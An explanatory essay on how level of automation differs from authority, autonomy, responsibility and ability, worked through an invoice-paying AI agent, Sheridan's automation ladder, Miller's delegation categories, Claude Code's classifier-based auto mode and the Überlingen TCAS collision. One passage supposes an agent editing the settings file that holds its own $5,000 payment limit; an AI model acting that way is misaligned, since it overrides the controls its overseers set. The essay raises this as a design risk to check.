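# How level of automation differs from authority, autonomy and responsibility

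## Four questions to ask about work handed to a machine

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, usually describe how work is handed to a machine by its "level of automation", on a scale from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. That single level is often used to describe four different things: how much of the work the machine does, who may make and overrule decisions, how independently the machine runs over time, and who is responsible for the outcome. These are easy to confuse because they change together in many workplaces.

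### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and has given them to a software agent, a program that uses an AI model and can act in other computer systems as well as produce text. Paying an invoice takes four subtasks: reading it, matching it to the order, deciding whether to pay, and releasing the payment. The agent does all four for the 900 invoices under $5,000, which average $800. For the other 100, which average $20,000, the agent does the first three and a clerk releases the payment. The agent works from 22:00 to 05:00, and finance staff read its log at 08:00. The clerk answers for the payments she releases, and the finance controller, who runs the company's accounts, answers for those the agent releases.

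People who ask how automated this company's payments are may want to know different things. A manager planning next year's staff wants to know how much work remains for the clerk. An auditor wants to know who may send $20,000 out of the company. The technician on call at night wants to know how long the agent runs with nobody watching. After a wrong payment, a lawyer will ask whose job it was to prevent it.

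### The four terms, and ability

The manager's question concerns the *level of automation*, which is how much of a function the machine performs rather than the human. A *function* is a piece of work with a purpose, such as paying invoices, and it usually breaks down into subtasks. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, quotes a definition in which a device accomplishes, "partially or fully", something that a human operator did before or conceivably could do. The word "partially" allows for levels, since a machine that can take over part of a function can take over a larger or a smaller part. In the invoice example, the agent reads, matches and decides on every invoice, and releases the money for the small ones. This answers the manager's question, but it describes only who does the work, not whether the clerk may refuse to pay a large invoice that the agent has approved.

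Whether the clerk may refuse is a matter of *authority*, which covers what an actor, human or machine, may decide or do, including the resources it may use. The agent may pay invoices under $5,000 from the company's account, and the clerk may pay the larger ones. Here the work and the authority are both divided at $5,000, but they don't have to be divided at the same point. If the clerk may also pay the smaller invoices but never does, her authority is wider than her share of the work.

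*Autonomy* is how independently a system operates over time, without human input or attention. The invoice agent has a lot of autonomy because it works through the night and nobody looks at the results until morning. People use this word less consistently than the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a broad definition in robotics, the ability to operate "without a human operator for a protracted period of time", and then defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Asking for consent counts as involvement, so an agent that must consult its user before each action ranks low on this definition, however well it works. It helps to separate the rule that the agent must ask, which concerns its authority, from the time it then spends waiting for a reply, which concerns its autonomy.

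The lawyer is asking about *responsibility*, the duty to see that an outcome is right. Someone assigns that duty beforehand, and with it comes *accountability*, the obligation to answer for the outcome afterwards to an organisation, a court or the public. The clerk is responsible for the large payments even though the agent did three of the four subtasks on each. The controller is responsible for the small ones without having handled any of them, and the agent is responsible for nothing. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the general rule that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine.

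A fifth notion, *ability*, gets confused with all of these. It is the skill, information, time and tools that an actor needs to do a task, and for an AI system it is usually called capability. If the agent handles a $20,000 invoice as accurately as an $800 one, it has the ability to pay both, but the company lets it pay only the smaller one. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) complain that discussions of autonomy often conflate what AI systems can do with what they should be allowed to do. They compare AI systems to office employees, who may need approval for a task even when they are fully able to do it alone. They add that a weaker system may get more freedom because its scope is tightly limited.

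According to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA's early Mars rovers were capable of doing more by themselves than NASA permitted. A failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely.

Confusing autonomy with ability also affects how researchers test agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, standard tests of how well an agent completes tasks. A high score is decent evidence that an agent can do the work, but no evidence of how often it will stop and consult someone, which Feng and colleagues think an evaluation of autonomy should measure.

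### Moving one and leaving the rest

Each of the five can change while the others stay almost where they were. Every row below alters one line of the invoice example.

| Change to the example | What moves | What stays almost still |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk types in the contents of every invoice in the afternoon, before the agent starts. | Level of automation falls, because a person now does the reading. | The agent's payment limit, its unattended night, and who answers for which payments |
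| The company raises the agent's limit from $5,000 to $6,000, in a month when no invoice falls between the two. | The agent's authority grows. | The work each party does, the agent's hours, and who answers for which payments |
| Staff read the log on Mondays instead of every morning. | Autonomy rises. | The division of work, the payment limit, and who answers for which payments |
| The clerk takes the controller's place in answering for the payments that the agent releases. | Responsibility passes to another person. | Everything the agent does, may do, and does unattended |
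| The vendor installs a model that makes fewer reading errors. | The agent's ability grows. | All four of the others |

When staff read the log only on Mondays, the controller answers for the same payments as before but has less chance of catching a wrong one while the bank can still recall it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) build their account of agents in regulated settings around this kind of link. The more autonomously an agent runs, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so its designers should narrow what it can affect. They put payments in their highest class of action, which is hard to undo, and point out that the difficulty depends on the action itself and not on who authorised it. A $20,000 payment is therefore just as hard to recover when the clerk has signed for it.

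Some changes affect both authority and autonomy. If the clerk had to approve every small payment before it went out, the agent would lose authority, and it could not finish its work overnight unless she stayed up to approve the payments. This overlap is probably the most common reason people treat authority and autonomy as the same thing. A rule about permission often affects timing, and an observer who sees only that effect will describe the whole change as a loss of autonomy.

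Aviation offers a clear real-world example of high automation with low autonomy. The Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), a US Department of Transportation report of a talk by the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, gives her estimate that the pilot flies by hand for two to seven minutes of an average flight. For the rest of the flight, the pilots watch outside, talk to air traffic control and stand ready to take over. Machines do most of the flying under continuous attention, whereas the invoice agent works with nobody watching. Pritchett also asked whether ultimate responsibility will still lie with the human operator as aircraft and cars approach full automation. There would be no need to ask this if the machine's share of the work determined who was responsible.

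Feng and colleagues describe the reverse combination, a hypothetical agent with little reach and a lot of autonomy. Its only tool is a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does large volumes of arithmetic without supervision. They compare it with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. This second agent can affect far more but is less autonomous.

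### Why one scale came to carry all four

The habit of treating these questions as one began in a setting where it did little harm. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer, watches it carry out the instructions and steps in when necessary. The report's abstract refers to the "degree of automation" and to "semiautonomous systems", and later researchers took from the report a ladder of ten levels that became the standard way to describe the relation between human and machine. For one operator and one vehicle, a single ladder probably left out little. As the computer took over more of the manipulation, it also made more of the choices and ran for longer between commands, and the operator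 presumably remained answerable at every level.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, recall that researchers had traditionally treated automation as a binary choice, with each task going either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels also improved on this approach by offering a way to keep the operator involved. Endsley and Kaber describe a level as "the degree of human operator and computer control". "Control" is a convenient word here because it can mean either doing the work or having authority over it.

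The word "responsibility" also has two uses. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, observe that Sheridan's levels assume some machine capability and specify who has responsibility for initiating, terminating or intervening in the machine's behaviour. Most people would call that authority, since a person can have the power to start and stop the machine without being answerable for the result. Official definitions can also combine separate ideas. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out, which covers both the work done and the machine's independence in doing it.

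In ordinary speech, "autonomous" is a catch-all word. Someone at the invoice company might call the agent more autonomous because it has taken over the reading, because it may now pay larger sums, because nobody checks its log until Monday, or because the clerk no longer has to answer for it. Bradshaw and colleagues find two senses in everyday use: self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The first is close to ability. The second includes both authority and autonomy, so even a careful speaker who keeps the two senses apart will still use one word for both authority and autonomy.

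Current research still conflates authority and responsibility. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how naval operators might work with fleets of uncrewed boats, says that level frameworks commonly serve to describe "how authority is distributed between humans and automation". Its next sentence presents the variety of such frameworks as different perspectives on how *responsibility* can be distributed between the two, so a reader could easily take the words for synonyms. At the invoice company, the agent has the authority to release small payments, but the controller has the responsibility for them. A single level used to describe the distribution of both would get one of them wrong. The trade magazine EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists the failure to identify responsibility for outcomes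 among the known criticisms of levels.

Zheng and colleagues separate the notions more than most, giving ability its own scale. Their other scale, for what an agent may do, still combines the rest. At higher levels, the agent has more permission to act, people supervise it less, and the organisation has to be ready to accept more accountability for what happens. They keep the scale simple because engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to apply it to the same systems, and they expect that reviewers would apply a more complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it.

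## Stating how much of the work the machine performs

The best-known scale for level of automation has ten levels and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles. Most readers now meet it in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank never intended the levels as guidance for designers. Whether the scale measures how much work the machine does depends on what changes from one level to the next.

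### The ladder row by row

| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The human makes every decision and takes every action. | (Starting point) |
| 2 | It lists all the options. | Work: the computer now produces the options. |
| 3 | It cuts the list to a few. | Work: the computer does part of the choosing. |
| 4 | It puts forward one option. | Work: the computer does the rest of the narrowing. |
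| 5 | It carries out that option if the human approves. | Work: the computer now acts, though only with consent. |
| 6 | It carries out the option unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. | Permission: silence now counts as consent. |
| 7 | It acts and then always tells the human. | Permission: the human loses the veto and gets a report afterwards. |
| 8 | It acts and tells the human only on request. | Reporting |
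| 9 | It acts and tells the human only if it decides to. | Reporting |
| 10 | It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human. | Permission and reporting: the human has no say and no claim to be told. |

The first four steps, from level 1 to level 5, give work to the computer. It first produces options, then narrows them, and finally carries one out. The large invoices in the earlier example are at level 4, because the agent recommends paying and the clerk releases the money herself. If she clicked "approve" and the agent then released the money, the invoices would be at level 5, and the agent would perform one more subtask.

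None of the five steps from level 5 to level 10 clearly adds to the machine's work. Suppose the company tries each of these levels in turn on the 900 small invoices, for which the agent does all four subtasks. At level 5 the clerk approves each payment, at level 6 she has an hour to stop it, at level 7 she reads about it afterwards, and by level 10 nobody can stop the agent or expect to hear from it. The agent performs 900 × 4 = 3,600 subtasks a month at each level. A computer at level 7 already chooses and acts without asking, so level 10, at which it "decides everything", does not clearly add any decisions.

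How much the clerk's work shrinks between levels 5 and 6 depends on how she approves the 900 payments at level 5. If she reads each invoice again and compares it with the order, she is repeating two of the agent's subtasks, and her effort belongs in any account of who does the work. She is still at level 5 on the ladder if she clicks "approve" 900 times without looking, though she then supplies consent and almost no work.

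A shorter scale has the same feature. Gawron describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris used in 1995: no automation, decision support, "consensual" artificial intelligence, "monitored" artificial intelligence and full automation. With decision support, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. At the three higher levels, the system decides and acts, and the levels differ only in whether the human must agree, may veto or has no part.

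These differences in permission may still matter a lot for safety. Endsley and Kiris found that people gave the highest percentage of correct responses under manual control and the lowest under full automation. Those two conditions differ both in how much the machine does and in how much say the human has, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference reduced correct responses. A study would have to hold the machine's work constant and vary only the human's say. Comparing the top three levels comes close to doing this.

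Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, similarly treats the ten levels as a scale for allocating authority, such as who makes the final decision. She writes that automation plays a more active part in decisions as the levels rise. This is clearly true of the lower half, but in the upper half the computer's part looks larger mainly because the human has less say.

The ladder also covers only some kinds of work. Its title in the 2000 paper limits it to "decision and action selection", so it leaves out reading and matching invoices, which are half of the subtasks in the example. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by distinguishing four classes of function that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The four invoice subtasks happen to fit these classes one for one. As Cummings notes,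 however, the same ten levels then apply to each class. An analyst can now say which kind of work a level refers to, but the level still combines how much of that work the machine does with what it is permitted to do.

### Where the task sits in a hierarchy

In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) also argues that Sheridan's levels describe a relationship of authority between human and automation but describe little of what either is doing. The four classes are an improvement, but he finds them coarse. For example, "Information acquisition automation is high" is less informative than saying that the automation decides how to point and configure the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator.

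Miller therefore describes the work as a hierarchy of tasks, in which each task breaks down into smaller ones. The *level of abstraction* is how high in this hierarchy the delegated task sits. In his example of a travel assistant, a manager who can say "Get me to LAX on Monday" delegates more than one who must also name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight and remember to request a car and a hotel, because the first manager's assistant makes those decisions itself. Whoever takes on a high-level task normally takes on all the tasks beneath it, although the supervisor can still limit how they are done.

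His main example is a military task called "Overfly target", which means getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to take images of it. It breaks down into tasks that include "Achieve Airborne", "Fly to Target", "Photograph Target" and a closing task called "Destage". "Fly to Target" breaks down again into "Fly to Waypoint", which the aircraft repeats as often as the route requires. An operator using Playbook, the delegation software that Miller describes, can in principle give orders at any of these three levels:

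- At the top, the operator orders "Overfly", and the software works out how to do everything below it.
- In the middle, the operator orders "Achieve Airborne" and then "Fly to Target". The software chooses a likely aircraft and develops a route, but the operator has decided on the stages.
- At the bottom, the operator orders one waypoint after another. The operator has now planned the route, and the software only has to get the aircraft from each point to the next.

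The aircraft may fly exactly the same path in all three cases, but the operator does a different amount of the planning before the machine starts. The ten-level ladder has no way to record this difference. Suppose one machine plans and flies the whole "Overfly" mission but must have its plan approved first, while another flies single legs to waypoints the operator has picked and needs no approval for any of them. The first is at about level 5 on the ladder and the second is near level 10, although the first does far more of the work.

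Permission can also vary within one mission. In Miller's illustration, the machine needs approval to get an aircraft airborne, has a free hand in flying to the target, may only recommend how to take the photograph, and must report what it did in the closing task. (His full set of permission categories, and a further dimension for the resources a machine may use, belong under authority.)

Miller separates what the machine does from what it may do, then combines them again in the term "level of automation". He defines a level as a combination of tasks, resources and the authority granted over each, and it rises when any of these rises. This captures what people often mean when they call a system "more automated", but it makes some comparisons impossible. For example, one machine may plan whole missions while another flies only single legs but has more authority. Miller gives no rule for weighing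 the first machine's higher abstraction against the second's greater authority. A rise in level also doesn't show by itself whether tasks, resources or authority increased.

Some researchers working on highly automated cars use "level of automation" more narrowly, to mean the machine's share of control. Their scale runs from the human doing all of the controlling to the machine doing all of it, and they treat authority separately. This usage is better for a manager who wants to know how much work is left for people. However, stating a share requires a total to measure it against, and a function rarely has an obvious unit of measurement.

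### Working out the share

To state a level of automation as a share, an analyst first fixes the function and the period, breaks the function into subtasks and marks who performs each of them. If a subtask sometimes falls to the machine and sometimes to a person, the analyst separates the cases. For a month of invoices, the result looks like this:

| Subtask | 900 invoices under $5,000 | 100 larger invoices | Times the agent performs it |
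|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Agent | Agent | 1,000 |
| Matching it to the order | Agent | Agent | 1,000 |
| Deciding whether to pay | Agent | Agent | 1,000 |
| Releasing the payment | Agent | Clerk | 900 |

Each of the 1,000 invoices needs four subtasks, so the agent and the clerk perform 4,000 subtasks in the month. The agent performs 3,900 of them, or 97.5%. In this calculation, the clerk's duty to release large payments counts only as work she does 100 times a month.

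The next decision is which unit to count in, and it can greatly change the answer. The time estimate in the second row below assumes that a person spent ten minutes on each invoice before the company had the agent, and that the clerk now takes six minutes to review and release each large one.

| Unit | The agent's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask performances | 3,900 of 4,000 | 97.5% |
| Staff time no longer needed | 9,400 of 10,000 minutes | 94% |
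| Invoices handled from start to finish | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Kinds of subtask that the agent always performs | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Money released | $720,000 of $2,720,000 | 26% |

All five figures describe the same month at the same company. The manager planning next year's staff should use time, because salaries pay for hours. Someone deciding how many invoices the company could process during the clerk's holiday needs the 90% figure. The share of money is a poor guide to labour, because releasing $20,000 takes no more effort than releasing $800. However, it would correct the impression that people have almost nothing to do with the company's payments. If an analyst states the unit and why they chose it, the reader can judge whether the figure suits the question.

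Counting the human time that the agent replaces gives a measure of its share of the work, but requires an estimate of how long the work would take without it. If the share were instead calculated by dividing the agent's running time by the total time that the agent and the clerk spend, a faster agent would appear to do less of the work.

Sometimes there are no separate subtasks to count. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system may both be turning the steering wheel at the same moment. The machine's part in such work is better described as a share of control. This share is usually an estimate, so a broad band such as "the machine does most of the steering" is better than a figure like 83%, which implies too much precision.

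### How the list of subtasks changes the figure

Counting subtasks can give different figures for the agent's share depending on how the work is divided, even if nobody at the company does anything differently. A vendor could raise the share by splitting "reading the invoice" into five subtasks: reading the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the amount and the bank details. Each invoice would then have eight subtasks, and the agent would perform 7,900 of 8,000, or 98.75%. A sceptical clerk could lower the share by leaving reading whole and splitting "releasing the payment" into logging in to the bank, entering the amount, confirming it and filing the receipt. Each invoice would then have seven subtasks, and the agent would perform 6,600 of 7,000, or about 94.3%.

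The pattern is easy to write down. If each invoice has *n* subtasks, and the clerk performs *k* of them on one invoice in ten, the agent's share is

share = 1 − 0.1 × *k*/*n*.

The original list has *k* = 1 and *n* = 4, which gives 97.5%. The vendor can bring the share as close to 100% as it likes by splitting only the agent's subtasks, which raises *n* and leaves *k* unchanged.

Miller's hierarchy has the same problem. Suppose an operator launches the aircraft, takes the photograph and does the closing task by hand, leaving only the flight to the target to the machine. Counting the four tasks at the second level of the hierarchy, the machine performs one of four, or 25%. If the route has twelve waypoints and the analyst counts each leg separately, the machine performs 12 of 15 tasks, or 80%. The second count splits the flight into tasks from the bottom level of the hierarchy but leaves the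 other three tasks at the middle level.

It is sensible to take all the subtasks from the same level of the hierarchy and to split one further only when different parties perform its parts. This doesn't produce a single correct list, because people can draw the hierarchy in more than one way. It is therefore safest to settle the list before calculating anything, publish it with the figure, and use the same list when comparing years.

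Even with a fair list, counting subtasks gives each one equal weight. Cummings describes the 2009 landing of a US Airways flight on the Hudson River, in which the captain had to decide whether to ditch or try for a nearby airport. After a complete engine failure in that type of Airbus, the flight-control system trims the aircraft, computes the ideal glide speed and readjusts the pitch for landing, a position that pilots find difficult to maintain. A count would credit the machine with three subtasks and the captain with one, although he decided where to land. An analyst could weight each subtask by importance, but the weights would be more disputable than the counts. It is simpler to name the subtasks that people kept. "The agent performs 97.5% of the subtasks, and the clerk releases the 100 largest payments" is only slightly longer than the percentage alone, and readers are much less likely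 to misunderstand it.

### Signs of a bad statement

Anyone told that a system has moved to a higher level should compare who performs each subtask, and how often, before and after the change. If neither has changed, the level of automation has not risen, even if the number on the ladder has. For example, a vendor who replaces the clerk's approval of small payments with a one-hour veto could truthfully advertise a move from level 5 to level 6, but the agent would still perform the same 3,600 subtasks. The difference is that a payment now goes out if the clerk does nothing. This may also save her some time, which the company should measure directly.

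The opposite error is also possible. If the agent starts reading invoices that the clerk used to type in, but still needs her approval for every payment, it stays at level 5 on the ladder while its share of the work grows.

Giving a single level for a whole system can also mislead. The invoice agent is at level 4 for large payments and about level 7 for small ones, so calling it "a level 7 agent" leaves out the clerk's role in large payments, and calling it "a level 4 agent" leaves out the 900 small payments a month that it makes without approval. An average can be even more misleading. The four permissions in Miller's overflight example correspond roughly to levels 5, 10, 4 and 7, which average 6.5. That falls between level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto, and level 7, where the machine acts and then reports. Level 6 describes none of the four tasks, and level 7 describes only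 one. Averaging also assumes that the steps between levels are equal in size, but the ten levels only give an order, like places in a race.

Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels of automation for the whole aircraft: flying by hand, flying on autopilot with flight guidance for short periods, and flying on autopilot with the flight management computer for hours at a time. The top two levels differ both in the equipment that does the work and in how long it stays engaged, so an airline that used the flight management computer for only ten minutes would have no obvious place on the scale. Gawron also describes an older scheme that avoids part of this problem. In 1987 Wiener rated the computer's part in controlling the aircraft separately from its part in monitoring, each on its own range from manual to automatic. An aircraft that flies itself while the crew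 watches the instruments then gets a high rating for control and a low one for monitoring.

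## Stating who may decide, approve and overrule

Two companies can give their invoice agents the same work and still run very different risks if only one agent has to wait for a clerk's consent. A statement of authority records this difference. It sets out what each party may do and who has *final authority*, meaning whose decision prevails when they disagree.

Authority usually varies from one action to another, so it helps to sort the actions into classes and answer five questions about each class:

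- Who may carry out the action?
- Whose consent do they need first?
- Who can stop or reverse it?
- What limits on money or other resources apply?
- Who may change any of these rules?

*Approval* is consent given before an action. *Override* is the power to stop or reverse an action that needs no consent. They differ most when nobody responds. If a clerk is on holiday, a payment that needs her approval waits, while one she can only override goes out.

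For the invoice company, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Invoices under $5,000 | Larger invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Who may release the payment? | The agent | The clerk |
| Whose consent does it need? | Nobody's | Nobody else's |
| Who can stop or reverse it? | Finance staff, who can ask the bank from 08:00 to recall it | The clerk, until she releases it |
| What limits apply? | Under $5,000 per invoice | None |
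| Who may change these rules? | The finance controller | The finance controller |

Writing the answers down makes gaps easier to see. Here, nobody has limited what the clerk may release. The table also doesn't show whether the clerk may pay a $20,000 invoice after the agent decides against paying it. If she may not, the agent has a lot of authority, because it can veto every large payment even though it can't release one. The rest of the example assumes that she may pay it.

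### Seven categories of permission

Miller, whose hierarchy of tasks helped to describe the machine's work, also provides terms for the consent and override questions. He distinguishes seven amounts of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate when delegating a task.

| Category | What the subordinate may do | The same permission for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act, with no duty to report | It pays, and nobody expects to hear about it. |
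| Inform | Decide and act, then report | It pays and writes a log that staff can read but not act on. |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | It pays after an hour unless the clerk stops it. |
| Approval | Plan, then act once the supervisor agrees | It prepares the payment and releases it when the clerk clicks "approve". |
| Recommend | Propose a course of action | It advises paying, and the clerk decides and chooses who releases the money. |
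| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's work and comment on it | The clerk processes the invoice, and the agent points out a mismatch. |
| None | Nothing | It has no part in the task. |

The agent's permission for large invoices is Recommend. For small invoices, it is Inform if the bank never returns the money, and closer to Override if the bank usually does. Miller notes that Override does not guarantee that a person can step in soon enough, or that stepping in won't make matters worse.

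These categories are clearer than the ten-level ladder because most of them differ only in permission. Recommend and Approval can also differ in who carries out the action, because the machine always does so under Approval, while the supervisor may do so under Recommend.

Policy determines some categories. In Miller's example, military rules require a human to approve every weapon release, so a machine can have at most Approval authority for any task that includes a release. Other categories depend on what is feasible. If a system gives people no way to inspect individual flight-control commands before they take effect, the machine must have Full or Inform authority over those commands.

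Miller deliberately leaves open which role the human plays, so a person can be the subordinate, as when a bank's software holds a clerk's payment until it has checked the account number. One machine can also need another's approval. The statement "the agent needs approval" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out who approves.

Readers should also check what an author means by "authority". *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines it as the requirement for an agent to execute a task. By this definition, the invoice agent has authority over everything it is assigned to do, including preparing large payments that the clerk may refuse. Its authority would be 97.5%, the same as its share of the subtasks. The definition suits the paper's simulation, which examines what happens when one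 party performs a task and another is accountable for it, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that must ask for approval from one that need not.

### Limits on money and other resources

A machine permitted to do a task may still need permission to use certain resources for it. Miller treats resources as a separate dimension, which he calls the *level of aggregation*, and gives them the same seven categories. In one of his examples, a subordinate may use its own company's drone with Full authority but must ask before using the battalion's. Another compares two assistants who could be booking the same trip, one who can make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit and one who must refer anything over $100.

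Money is often the most important resource in business, and measuring a machine's authority by money can give a very different result from counting tasks. The invoice agent has the final say on paying 90% of the invoices but only 26.5% of the money paid each month ($720,000 of $2,720,000).

The next table compares this arrangement with two alternatives. In the first, the company removes the $5,000 limit and the agent pays everything. In the second, the agent also releases every payment, but only after the clerk clicks "approve".

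| Arrangement | Agent's share of the subtasks | Invoices paid on the agent's say alone | Money paid on the agent's say alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 limit | 97.5% | 90% | 26.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clerk approves every payment | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the limit raises the level of automation by only 2.5 percentage points, because the agent takes over 100 more of the 4,000 subtasks. But the agent's authority by value almost quadruples. A manager who saw only the level of automation would think the company had made a small adjustment. The bottom two rows have the same level (if a click doesn't count as a subtask) but opposite distributions of authority.

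The 26.5% is what the agent paid in an ordinary month, but the agent could have paid much more without breaking any rule. If all 900 small invoices had been for just under $5,000, it would have released nearly $4.5 million. A fraudster could send 200 false invoices for $4,900 each, or $980,000 in total, and the agent would be permitted to pay them all. A dishonest supplier could also split a $20,000 invoice into five of $4,000 so that none reached the clerk.

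The company therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. The agent pays out about $24,000 on an average night, so a ceiling of $50,000 a night would rarely interrupt ordinary work. The ceiling would barely change the agent's level of automation or its usual share of the money, but it would greatly reduce the most the agent could lose in one night.

### Permission to change the rules

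Researchers who work on highly automated cars separate *control authority*, permission to perform a given share of the driving, from *change authority*, permission to change how the driving is divided. For example, a driver might be free to switch lane-keeping on and off, while the car may only suggest doing so. In an emergency, the same car might be allowed to take over the braking by itself but not to refuse when the driver takes it back. A statement of change authority should therefore specify both who may make a change and in which direction. Letting a machine hand work back to a person is usually much less risky than letting it take on more.

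Many parties can have change authority over one machine. An example is Claude Code, a software agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code. It originally asked its user for consent before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans would start in a mode where a classifier, a separate automated check, reviews each action instead. In Miller's terms, the agent still has Approval authority at most, but the classifier now gives most of the approvals.

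Several parties can change this arrangement:

- Anthropic chose the new default for customers who had not set their own.
- An organisation's administrators can fix a different default or turn the automatic mode off.
- A user can switch modes during a session.
- The software goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The classifier's decision is therefore final within the mode, but the user has some control over whether the mode applies.

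Change authority is easy to leave out of a description because it isn't used day to day, but it can make the other limits worthless. If the invoice agent can edit the settings file that contains its $5,000 limit, it can change that limit to any amount. Anyone checking a handover should ask where the limits are stored and who can edit them.

### An adviser that pilots must obey

A machine can have great authority while doing little of the work. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots how to avoid them. TCAS does none of the flying, so on the ten-level ladder it would be at about level 4, where the computer suggests one option. Yet pilots must follow its advice even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

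The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US regulator's account of a collision in 2002, explains how TCAS works. The equipment sends signals to other aircraft's transponders, which are radio devices that report identity and altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre, but not do so yet. At 35 seconds, it gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that their advisories don't conflict. The pilots should react immediately and be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. They tell the controller afterwards, when they have time.

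Pilots must follow the controller's instructions until a resolution advisory arrives, when final authority passes to the machine and they must follow the advisory instead. *ACAS Bulletin 22* (ACAS is the generic name for such equipment) reports that pilots had been ignoring controllers' instructions without permission after only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on the display.

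The pilots can also overrule the advisory in one case. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the advisory despite a conflicting instruction from the controller, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". A complete statement of authority therefore ranks the advisory above the controller and includes that exception for the pilots.

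TCAS can't enforce any of this. Its authority consists entirely of a duty regulators have placed on pilots, so a description of the equipment alone would not show it.

### The collision at Überlingen

The ranking was much less clear on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. A Tupolev airliner was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while working at two stations and mostly attending to a third aircraft.

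The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, and the FAA's account give the sequence (the times are in UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. Both aircraft descend. |
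| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not take in the message. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the contradiction and pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. According to the BFU, nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority.

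The two crews had learned opposite rules. The Tupolev's flight operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual followed FAA guidance, which put the advisory first. The equipment manufacturer's guide could support either reading, since it called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also stressed the need to follow it over a controller's instruction. The investigators concluded that both crews had acted in line with their training. They still listed the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause.

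Either rule would probably have kept the aircraft apart that night if both crews had followed it. The FAA states that there would have been no collision if both had obeyed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to leave 36,000 feet. If both crews had obeyed only him, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at that height and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

The investigators nevertheless had a good reason to prefer TCAS. A resolution advisory appears only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are not working well enough, and by then there may be too little time to consult anyone. A similar conflict had already occurred over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747 crew followed a mistaken instruction to descend instead of their TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their own advisory to descend. Abrupt last-second manoeuvres prevented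 a collision but seriously injured nine people.

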